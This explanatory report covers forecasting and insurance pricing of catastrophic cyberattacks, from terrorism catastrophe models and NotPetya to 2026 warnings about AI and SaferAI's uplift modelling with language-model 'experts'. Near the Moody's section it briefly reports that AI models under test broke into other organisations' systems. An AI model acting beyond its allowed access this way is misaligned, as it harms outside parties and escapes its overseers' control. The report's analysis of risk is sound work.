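The warnings about the United States were not clearly failures, because Biden gave no probability and issued his warning so that companies would strengthen their defences. If the chance of a serious attack was 30% before the warning and 5% afterwards, a forecaster who said 30% beforehand was right at the time but, if no attack follows, will get a worse Brier score than one who said 5%.

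Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for two forecasts, one if companies adopt a given defence and one if they don't, and scoring only the forecast that matches what companies do. But the companies that expect an attack may be the most likely to adopt the defence, so the difference between the forecasts need not equal the defence's effect. Assigning the defence to companies at random would solve this for ordinary attacks, but nobody can do that for a whole country.

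### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast general questions about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question on Metaculus. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals did finish ahead of every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had trailed by 20 points.

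Results from other contests are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded that AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his opinion of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup when he wrote in August, and AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

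These systems could make forecasting much cheaper. A company could ask for thousands of forecasts about its own systems, update them daily and check them every month, which no human panel would agree to do. But adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. Bots may also share errors if they rely on the same underlying models, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked independently.

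### Does the skill carry over to rare attacks?

Forecasting tournaments have shown that some people, and now some AI systems, forecast better than others on questions that resolve within months, and that training helps. Nobody has shown that this skill carries over to forecasting cyberattacks, though advice for security staff often assumes it does. Ohio State University's *Superforecasting*, a review of Tetlock's book on the subject, recommends that practitioners copy the superforecasters' habits when they forecast cyberattacks. The habits are sensible, but the volunteers in Tetlock's research mostly forecast elections, conflicts and economic figures.

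Good average accuracy can also hide errors on the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but the crowds made systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

The closest comparison is a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject specialists about the risk of global catastrophes by 2100 and had them debate for months. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) reported that the median specialist put the chance of a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 9%. The debate barely narrowed the gap. When the institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions, accuracy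 on them had little relation to how high people had put the long-term risks, so the scores could not be used to decide which side to believe.

A tournament on cyberattacks could show how large attacks have to be before forecasts become less accurate. The organisers would ask the same forecasters how many attacks next year will cause losses of more than $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. The smaller attacks would produce enough outcomes to test calibration within a year, and the $100 million attacks perhaps within several. If the forecasts stayed accurate as the attacks became rarer, there would be some reason to trust forecasts of $1 billion attacks. Organisers would learn less about an attack by a state that had never tried anything similar, since the smaller attacks would mostly come from criminals.

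## Insurers price an attack without precedent

Insurers must price a catastrophic attack before anyone knows whether the forecasts of it were right. Until 11 September 2001, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost insurers over $40 billion. Risk-modelling firms then adapted their hurricane and earthquake models to terrorism. These catastrophe models simulate many possible disasters to estimate how often losses exceed a given size. Modellers later built similar simulations for cyberattacks. In 2026, insurers using them kept cutting prices while intelligence agencies and a leading banker warned of rising danger.

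### The terrorism models of 2002

Three firms released terrorism models in 2002, according to the magazine CFO (2014). The mathematician Gordon Woo created the one for Risk Management Solutions (RMS). He used game theory because terrorists, unlike storms, respond to security.

Woo assumed that protecting one target would push attackers toward softer ones. *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005) gives the example of American embassies, which the US government strengthened or moved after the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. In November 2003, terrorists scouted the relocated American mission in Istanbul, found it too secure, and bombed the British consulate and a bank instead.

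The number of attacks was harder to model. Hurricane models usually assume a Poisson process, in which one event leaves the chance of the next unchanged. Woo argued that major terrorist attacks don't behave like this, because governments tighten security after each one. RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011) describes three inputs for the frequency of attacks: the number of plots a year, the share that get past the authorities, and a factor that reduces the chance of further attacks after one succeeds. For the United States, RMS assumed an average of four large plots a year, of which 80% to 90% would fail.

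Suppose there are four plots in a year and each has a 15% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 48%. If the plots were independent, the chance of two or more successes would be 11%. If tighter security after the first success cut the chance for each remaining plot to 3%, the chance of two or more would be 2.4%. An insurer that could survive one attack but not two would need much less capital under the second assumption.

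RMS presented its method as a move away from expert opinion and towards social network analysis, the study of who is in contact with whom. Larger plots create more contacts for the authorities to discover. CFO reports RMS's estimate that a plot with ten members has a 5% chance of escaping detection. If each member were equally likely to give the plot away, independently of the others, the chance would be 55% for a plot with two members and 0.3% for one with 19, the number of hijackers in the September 11 attacks.

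Much still depended on judgement. To support its failure rate, RMS cited Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the 2001 attacks, who claimed seven successes and 32 abandoned targets, an 82% failure rate. He made that claim in American custody, after CIA interrogators had tortured him, and it covered attacks around the world. For attacks without precedent, such as nuclear terrorism, Woo also recommended event trees, in which experts assign a likelihood to each way of obtaining the material. Those experts faced the same difficulties as the ones who worked on the bioterrorism assessment.

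These judgements affect the price of insurance. Suppose 0.5% of successful attacks would hit a particular building, causing average damage of $200 million. Four plots a year with a 15% success rate produce an average of 0.6 successes, so the expected damage to the building is 0.6 × 0.005 × $200 million, or $600,000 a year. With a 5% success rate, it's $200,000.

### Did later plots match the model?

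In 2011 RMS wrote that its probabilities for targets and methods had "proven highly consistent" with later attacks and plots. Testing that claim would require obtaining the probabilities from before the attacks and comparing their accuracy with that of a simple rule such as "expect bombs in big cities". Outsiders would find this difficult because RMS supplied its probabilities to paying clients. RAND researchers used the RMS model in their 2005 monograph, but to compare the risk to different cities rather than to test its probabilities. RMS had also co-founded RAND's centre for terrorism risk.

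The frequency assumptions are easier to check. RMS counted nearly 40 plots in the United States in the decade after 2001 and no successful large attack. If each plot had a 10% chance of success, the chance that all 40 would fail would be about 1.5%. At 20%, it would be about one in 7,500. The failure rate the model assumes for plots therefore looks too low for the United States. RMS called its figure of four plots a year conservative because no attack had succeeded, but that was roughly the number of plots it had counted, so the conservative assumption was the failure rate.

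The count of plots is uncertain too. John Mueller, a political scientist who compiled case studies of the American plots, found that informants or undercover officers were involved in many of them. Some of those plots might never have become dangerous without that help, so including them raises the number of plots and the failure rate. RMS also gave two definitions of a large attack. One required only the force of a car bomb, while the other required $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths, 500 injuries or "massively symbolic damage". A plot could meet the first definition without being able to meet the second.

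Later events partly support the argument about plot size. In the next few years, the deadliest jihadist attacks in the United States were in San Bernardino in 2015, which two people carried out, and in Orlando in 2016, which one person carried out. But a team of about ten killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, so large plots could still succeed in a country with capable security services.

The principle of displacement is harder to refute because it can account for attacks moving in opposite directions, depending on who improves security first. In 2005 Woo expected better security at insured commercial buildings to push attacks towards public places such as railways. In 2011 RMS reported that better security at government buildings had pushed terrorists towards commercial targets, and cited a finding that attacks on hotels had more than doubled in a decade. An insurer can use the principle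 to predict which way attackers will move after a known change in security, but also needs to know how many will move.

Many buyers and insurers remained doubtful. Robert Hartwig, an insurance economist, told Congress in 2014 that accurately estimating the frequency of attacks was extremely difficult and perhaps often impossible. Insurers could limit their losses without estimating frequency. They drew a circle around a likely target, often with a radius of 400 metres, added up everything they insured inside it, and stopped selling policies there when the total became too large. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 also limited their losses by committing the government to pay part of the cost of a major attack. A low price for terrorism insurance could therefore reflect this commitment as well as a low chance of attack.

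### From a circle on a map to shared software

A cyber insurer can't separate its risks by location, because a hotel in Ohio and a factory in Germany may use the same cloud provider. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, describes shared providers of computing power, cloud services and AI models as points of failure that could cause losses across many industries at once.

A cyber catastrophe model starts with a list of possible events, such as a long outage at a cloud provider or malicious code in a popular program's update. Analysts estimate each event's yearly probability from past incidents and their own judgement. The model then estimates which insured companies depend on the affected product, how long each would be out of action, and what the insurer would owe after deductibles and limits. It simulates thousands of years of such events and ranks the years by total loss. This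 ranking produces an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses will reach or exceed each amount.

A 1-in-200-year loss is the amount that losses have a 0.5% chance of reaching in any year. In 10,000 simulated years, it is the 50th-largest annual loss. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year that bad across all their risks combined.

Suppose an insurer faces three possible catastrophes, which never happen in the same year:

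| Event | Yearly probability | Insurer's loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | 2% | $100 million | 2.6% |
| Malicious software update | 0.4% | $400 million | 0.6% |
| Self-spreading destructive malware | 0.2% | $900 million | 0.2% |

The insurer has a 0.6% chance of losing at least $400 million and a 0.2% chance of losing $900 million, so its 1-in-200-year loss is $400 million. Its average catastrophe loss is $5.4 million a year (2% × $100 million + 0.4% × $400 million + 0.2% × $900 million).

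If another analyst puts the probability of the malicious update at 0.2% instead of 0.4%, the average loss falls only to $4.6 million, but the chance of losing at least $400 million falls to 0.4%, below the 0.5% threshold. The 1-in-200-year loss is then $100 million, a quarter of the earlier figure. Real models contain many more events, so their curves are smoother, but the far end still depends on probabilities that nobody can check against a long record.

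Commercial models disagree about rare, large losses. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared leading vendors' models of the global cyber insurance market and found 1-in-200-year losses ranging from about $16 billion to about $33 billion. Annual premiums for the whole market were around $15 billion, so the estimates range from about one year's premiums to about two. This twofold difference is small compared with the disagreements among experts on nuclear terrorism. But the true figure may still lie outside the range, because modellers draw on the same few incidents and may all have left out the same event.

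AI makes such omissions more likely. Insurance Times (2026) reports that CyberCube found that insurers treat AI as a multiplier on existing risks, not as a separate kind of risk. In the example, tripling all three probabilities would raise the 1-in-200-year loss from $400 million to $900 million. But multiplying probabilities cannot add an event missing from the table, such as the failure of an AI provider that most of the insured companies depend on.

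### NotPetya and the meaning of war

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The code, later called NotPetya, spread by itself through company networks and made computers unusable. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. It reached multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez, through their Ukrainian offices. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

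The victims were in different industries and countries, so an insurer would normally have considered the risks well spread. Many also claimed under ordinary property policies whose insurers had never charged for covering cyberattacks, a problem known as silent cyber. An insurer that had checked only its cyber policies would have missed much of its exposure.

Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. Its property insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a non-military company that sold accounting software to commercial customers. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court heard the case. In 2022, Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich over a claim of about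 $100 million.

Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. To apply the exclusion for state-backed attacks, an insurer usually has to show that a state was responsible, but governments may take months to decide who was responsible or may never say publicly. There has not yet been an attack on the scale of NotPetya under the new wording.

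These disputes make it harder to infer the probability of an attack from a premium. Suppose a state-backed attack has a 2% yearly chance of causing a group of policyholders $500 million in losses. If their insurer had to cover all the losses, its expected cost would be $10 million a year. If there is a 60% chance that a court would uphold the exclusion, the expected cost falls to $4 million. The premium could then fall by $6 million a year even though the likelihood of an attack and the losses it would cause haven't changed.

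### Why ordinary claims reveal little

Insurers work out the cost of common incidents from claim frequency and severity, which Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines as the number of claims per policy and the average cost per claim. Neither figure shows whether many policyholders could suffer a loss on the same day.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and it will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that all the firms use one supplier's software, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that they all lose $1 million when it fails. Each firm's chance of a loss is still 1%, and the insurer's average yearly loss is still $10 million. But each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying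 $1 billion. It would have an 82% chance of seeing no losses in twenty years.

Insurers have plenty of claims data about ordinary losses such as email fraud, so they can estimate the cost of these quite well, but they have almost no evidence about a failure at a shared supplier.

The victim of an attack can also be a supplier or customer of many other businesses. An attack in 2025 stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and losses spread through its suppliers to the wider economy. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, competition has led some insurers to cover interruptions caused by attacks on a policyholder's suppliers. This makes the policies more useful, but it also makes a single attack more likely to lead to claims on many of them at once.

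### Two warnings in 2026

In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urges company leaders to fix flaws faster, replace unsupported systems and use AI for defence, but it gives no probability of an attack or estimate of losses.

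CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, but did not cite specific secret sources or methods. Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026) presented this as a forecast of attacks. But the agencies had used "months" for the change in what AI models could do, and wrote that adversaries were already using AI.

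Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, became more worried about advanced AI models over the year. In April he played down the danger. In May he called it "very high risk" at an event held by Anthropic, which made the Mythos model, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. In October he told Bloomberg TV that the risk had risen tenfold since Mythos was released, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). He said AI had created vulnerabilities that the bank hadn't known about.

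Dimon appears to have meant that the risk from AI had risen tenfold, not all cyber risk. The Chinese-language account by 杨, *摩根大通CEO：Anthropic“Mythos”模型问世后，AI风险飙升10倍*, quotes him in those terms. If AI had been responsible for 2% of expected cyber losses, a tenfold rise in that part would increase the total by 18%. If its share had been 30%, the total would increase by 270%. He also didn't say whether the tenfold figure referred to the number of attacks, their chance of success or the damage, so nobody could score his statement as a forecast. The same is true of the World Economic Forum's "catastrophic cyber event".

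### What happened to prices and claims

Cyber insurance rates fell by 4% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth fall in a row, while American rates were flat, according to the broker Marsh's quarterly price index (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Cuts had been larger in Europe. S&P Global cites an average reduction of 7% in Britain in the first quarter. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, pointed out that insurers' prices did not yet reflect Dimon's warnings.

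The thirteen quarters of falling prices began in the third quarter of 2023, almost three years before Dimon's warnings, so they are not evidence against him. Insurers' behavior after the warnings is a better test, and by the autumn insurers in the American market had at least stopped cutting prices.

Claims were more worrying. Travelers, a large American insurer, recorded 57% more claims for financial fraud and email compromise in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase is relative to the amount of business it insured, if Travelers measures frequency as Chubb does. *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) adds that these make up about half of the company's cyber claims and that severity has risen by about 30% since 2023. If all other claims had stayed level, total claims would have risen by about 22%. *AI Is Changing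 Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a typical fraud of this kind, in which an employee joins a video call with someone who appears to be the chief executive of the parent company.

Other figures are harder to interpret. *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the FBI recorded $21 billion in American cybercrime losses, 26% more than the year before. That total includes frauds against individuals, which a company's cyber policy doesn't cover. The broker Aon recorded 38% more cyber and technology incidents in 2025. Over a similar period, the number of cyber policies in force grew by 35%, according to the rating agency Fitch (Claims Journal, *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch*, 2026). If Aon's business had grown at that rate, incidents per policy would have risen by only about 2%. Aon's and Fitch's figures cover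 different groups of customers, so this calculation only illustrates why the 38% may overstate the rise in each customer's risk.

### Cheap capital

A premium has to cover expected claims, expenses and a return on the capital the insurer holds against a bad year. Suppose a $100 premium consists of $45 for ordinary claims, $10 for catastrophes, $30 for expenses and $15 for profit. Ordinary claims then rise by 10%, to $49.50, but a new competitor forces the insurer to cut the premium to $96. Profit falls to $6.50. The price has dropped by 4% even though the insurer knows the risk has increased.

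Marsh's figures fit this explanation well. Cyber insurance prices fell slightly less than the 5% average for commercial insurance in the third quarter, while property insurance prices fell by 10%. Marsh cited new competitors, favourable terms for reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and a mild American hurricane season. The mild season left insurers with more capital, which can lower the price of cyber insurance too.

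Rising claims would eventually show in insurers' profits. S&P Global Ratings found that the sector was still broadly profitable but that margins were tightening. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported rising loss ratios, meaning that claims were taking a larger share of premiums. S&P Global Ratings thought a gradual recovery in prices was more likely than underwriting losses followed by sharp increases. Competition therefore explains the falling prices well, but how much the risk has grown remains unclear, because insurers were partly paying for the price cuts out of their margins.

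### Better defences and narrower cover

S&P Global Ratings also credits faster detection of attacks, stricter security requirements and better preparation by customers. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Allianz found claims had become somewhat less severe in recent periods. This is evidence that defences reduce the cost of some attacks. It does not fit the increase in severity at Travelers, although the two insurers have different customers. Over a longer period, losses have grown. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier.

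Insurers also choose their customers. If they refuse firms with weak security, their claims can fall while attackers hit those firms instead. Insurers' profits would then be a poor measure of the risk to companies in general. Most of that risk is uninsured, and cyber insurance brings in less than 1% of the world's property and casualty premiums.

Exclusions explain less of the fall in prices. Insurance Business cites an estimate from the security company SentinelOne that insurers deny more than 40% of cyber claims, mainly because customers lacked required controls or reported incidents late, rather than because of exclusions. SentinelOne sells such controls, so it has an interest in the finding. Marsh found that buyers across commercial insurance could generally get broader cover and higher limits, which suggests that narrower policies don't explain the lower prices. Exclusions for war and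 major state-backed attacks, however, can remove part of the catastrophe risk without affecting ordinary claims.

### Claims that arrive late

Cyber claims can take a long time to settle, especially when victims sue. An insurer setting prices in September 2026 would have had only a few months of claims since Mythos arrived, many of them incomplete. This delay explains why insurers could not yet measure the effect of the newest models, but not why they kept cutting prices. An insurer who believed losses were about to multiply would raise its prices before the claims came in.

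Insurers also have trouble identifying AI's part in a loss. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI ranks second among business risks in Allianz's annual survey but is not among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Allianz thinks many AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability. But a fraud recorded as "email compromise" costs the insurer the same amount. Mislabelling can hide why claims rose, but a tenfold rise in total cyber losses would be visible however the claims were labelled.

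### Were the warnings exaggerated?

The people who issued the warnings had reasons to speak strongly. The Five Eyes agencies wanted companies to improve their security, and would rather give an unnecessary warning than miss an attack. JPMorgan had become an Anthropic partner by May, according to Fortune (2026). But Dimon also said at that month's event that cyber had been the bank's biggest risk for years, and a large bank can see attacks on its own systems that never become insurance claims.

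Moody's, the rating agency that bought RMS in 2021, took a more moderate view in its 2026 outlook. It found that AI had so far strengthened existing methods, such as phishing and deepfakes (convincing imitations of real people), and shortened some attacks from weeks to hours, but had not created new categories of attack. Moody's expected fully autonomous, adaptive malware to take another three to five years, though it saw early signs of autonomous attacks. Such malware may arrive sooner, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged, according to 杨, that models under test unintentionally broke into other organisations' systems.

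The insurer Coalition's *How AI is Impacting Cyber Risks* (2026) draws on claims from more than 110,000 policyholders and separates the areas where AI has caused a surge in claims from those where it hasn't yet. It also identifies the stages of an attack that criminals still carry out by hand. In November, Underhill (2026) reported in *Coalition* the company's warning that AI could raise claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more common. This fits the Travelers figures and suggests that the warnings were right that ordinary crime would rise, but it doesn't support the claim of a tenfold rise in all cyber losses.

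Ordinary claims can't show whether the chance of a catastrophe has risen tenfold, and premiums aren't much better evidence. Suppose a $30 billion event had a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Its expected annual cost would be $150 million, about 1% of the industry's $15.3 billion in premiums in 2024. If the chance rose tenfold, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion, about 10% of premiums. Insurers would also need more capital, but competition can move prices by that much in a year or two.

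Catastrophe bonds offer a more direct price for extreme events. Investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If a one-year bond pays 10 percentage points more than a safe investment, and an investor expects to lose everything in a disaster, she should refuse the bond when she thinks the chance of disaster is above about 9%. She may also refuse it at 2% because she dislikes an uncertain risk or can earn more elsewhere. The price therefore gives a rough upper limit on the probability buyers assign to the disaster, not their best estimate of it.

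Too few cyber bonds exist to provide much evidence even of that. By July 2026, S&P Global Ratings had found only one new issue that year, a $35 million bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re that covers major cloud outages. S&P attributed the small number mainly to the low cost of ordinary reinsurance. A bond on cloud outages would also provide no evidence about an attack that left the cloud running but destroyed its customers' files, as NotPetya destroyed files on company office computers.

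## Modelling the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Jamie Dimon described the rise in risk from AI with a single figure, whereas SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, makes separate estimates for the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack to estimate uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases an attacker's success, number of attacks or harm done. They estimated the risk without AI mostly from past data and relied on judgement to estimate the uplift.

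AI companies' safety policies usually set thresholds for a model's abilities. For example, a company adds safeguards if a model scores above a certain level on a hacking test. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that such thresholds measure only the source of a risk, not the risk itself. They want to be able to say that if a model scores above some level, the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion with 90% confidence. A regulator could then set a limit on the expected damage, much as American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

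### From a test score to a yearly loss

The study calculates the expected harm from each kind of attack as a product of four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

This resembles the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but the first two factors replace the probability of an attack with an expected number of attempts. The method has six steps:

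1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and split the probability of success into the steps that the attack requires.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose tests of AI ability, called benchmarks, that seem relevant to the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task.
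6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of yearly harm.

In the last step, each draw takes all its values from a single expert. If one expert is pessimistic about every factor, their draws combine high values and produce some very large totals. Mixing values from different experts would average out much of the disagreement between them and make the result look more certain than it is.

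The scenarios range from an amateur to the best hacking unit of a leading state:

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small or medium-sized firm | Phishing, then redirecting an invoice payment |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized organisation with valuable data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized firm | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
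| Criminal group of about ten | Bank or online business | Flooding a site with traffic |
| Criminal group of about ten | Small or medium-sized firm | Ransomware |
| Criminal group of about ten | Large firm | Ransomware |
| Leading state unit | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading state unit | Large electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top state unit | Arms manufacturer | Espionage |

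The analysts used the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, as the steps within an attack. These steps include initial access, lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) and exfiltration (copying data out).

### How small changes compound

The analysts use probabilistic risk analysis to combine the steps, so an attack in the model succeeds only if every step succeeds. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. The four factors also multiply, so if there are 20% more attackers, each makes 20% more attempts, those attempts succeed 20% more often, and each successful attack does 20% more harm, the yearly harm roughly doubles.

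Errors in estimating the steps compound in the same way. An analyst who thinks AI has raised the chance of success at each of the five steps to 90%, when the true figure is 85%, will predict that 59% of attacks succeed instead of 44%.

### A baseline for ransomware

Murray and colleagues publish the full baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal organisation. They break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software flaws, steal data and encrypt the files.

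To estimate the number of such groups, the analysts start with 700 "affiliates", the individuals and groups who rent ransomware. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of ten people and that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size. Survey figures suggest that 40% of attacks use more than one form of extortion and 29% begin with a software flaw. The analysts apply both percentages to the remaining groups, which leaves about ten, with a range from 1 to 40.

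Several of these numbers are weak. The analysts estimate that about 80 organisations rent out ransomware, but they count the affiliates of only eight. They use the two survey figures as shares of groups, but the figures are shares of attacks, and one group can use several methods. They get the ends of the range by setting several assumptions all low or all high. That would make the range too wide if the errors were unrelated, but the range doesn't account for any error in the figure of 700.

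The analysts estimate 200 attempts per group each year. This is a compromise between about 150, their estimate of what ten people could manage, and 350, which they derived from past attacks. Nine of the steps can fail, with chances of success that include 60% for initial access, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for lateral movement. Together they give a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the other $165,000 is the expected ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The yearly harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000, or about $104 million. (The study rounds the cost down and gets $102 million.)

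The analysts checked their estimates against recorded ransom payments. The estimates imply about $210,000 in ransoms for each member of a group. If all 3,000 or so ransomware criminals earned that much, the total would be roughly $600 million, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. This gives some support to the combined estimates of attempts, success and ransoms, but none to the number of groups, which cancels out when the analysts divide by the number of people. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the harm. The estimate of those costs comes from a survey that asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack, so it may be too high for a typical one.

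### What nine experts expected from AI

Past data can't show how much a future AI system will help, so the analysts asked cybersecurity experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. They gave two rounds of estimates under the IDEA procedure, with a workshop in between. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons.

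The experts disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in few new groups, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware organisation is earning its trust, and one such organisation had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware. AI could take over the slowest technical work and so allow more attacks, but a group that attacks more often attracts more attention. The experts were particularly unsure whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

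They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The difference is partly due to the fact that a probability can't exceed 100%. A step with an 80% chance of success can become at most a quarter more likely to succeed, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

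Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's should usually give wider ranges, because they have more reason to doubt themselves. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly accounted for disagreement. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of ability.

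### Language models in the role of experts

Asking people about all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues instead gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst, and asked it for estimates in each role. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. For eight of the nine scenarios, these simulated experts were the only source of the uplift estimates.

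In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and harm are each half as large, the total is one-eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

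The study's appendix gives only the simulated experts' values for this scenario. The table multiplies the most likely value of each factor, first without AI, then with the best AI in the study's 2025 benchmark results, and finally with an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks used:

| Factor | No AI | Best AI in 2025 results | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
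| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly harm | $104 million | $260 million | $590 million |

AI at the 2025 level multiplies the harm by 2.5, although no single factor doubles. Most of the increase comes from the higher chance of success.

The uncertainty is far larger than the increase in harm. In the study's simulations, the 90% range for yearly harm was $9 million to $1.7 billion with the 2025 AI and $30 million to $2.9 billion with the stronger AI, so the two ranges overlap almost entirely. The most common simulated result for the 2025 AI, $103 million, is not directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million, so their closeness does not mean that AI added no harm. The baseline is a product of most likely values, like the figures in the table, and the most common result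 in a distribution with a long upper tail can be far below that product.

### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

Across the nine scenarios, AI at the 2025 level increased the expected harm in seven and reduced it in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. More capable attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than weaker ones, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the uplift across scenarios.

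The analysts included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so most were likely to show uplift. The result therefore does not mean that AI helps with seven-ninths of cyberattacks.

The two reductions are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also found a fault in their estimates. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the most likely value rises. The study calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the baseline is 1, 10 and 49, the average is 15. If a simulated expert answers 8, 11 and 14, the most likely value rises by 10%, but the average falls to 11.

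The paper describes its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It treats comparisons between scenarios as more useful, for example for deciding which attacks to defend against first. Those comparisons also need caution, because the fault in the ranges affected some scenarios more than others and could have changed their ranking.

### Testing the simulated experts

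A study with human experts can take three to four months, while a panel of language models takes minutes. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether such panels are good enough to use. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

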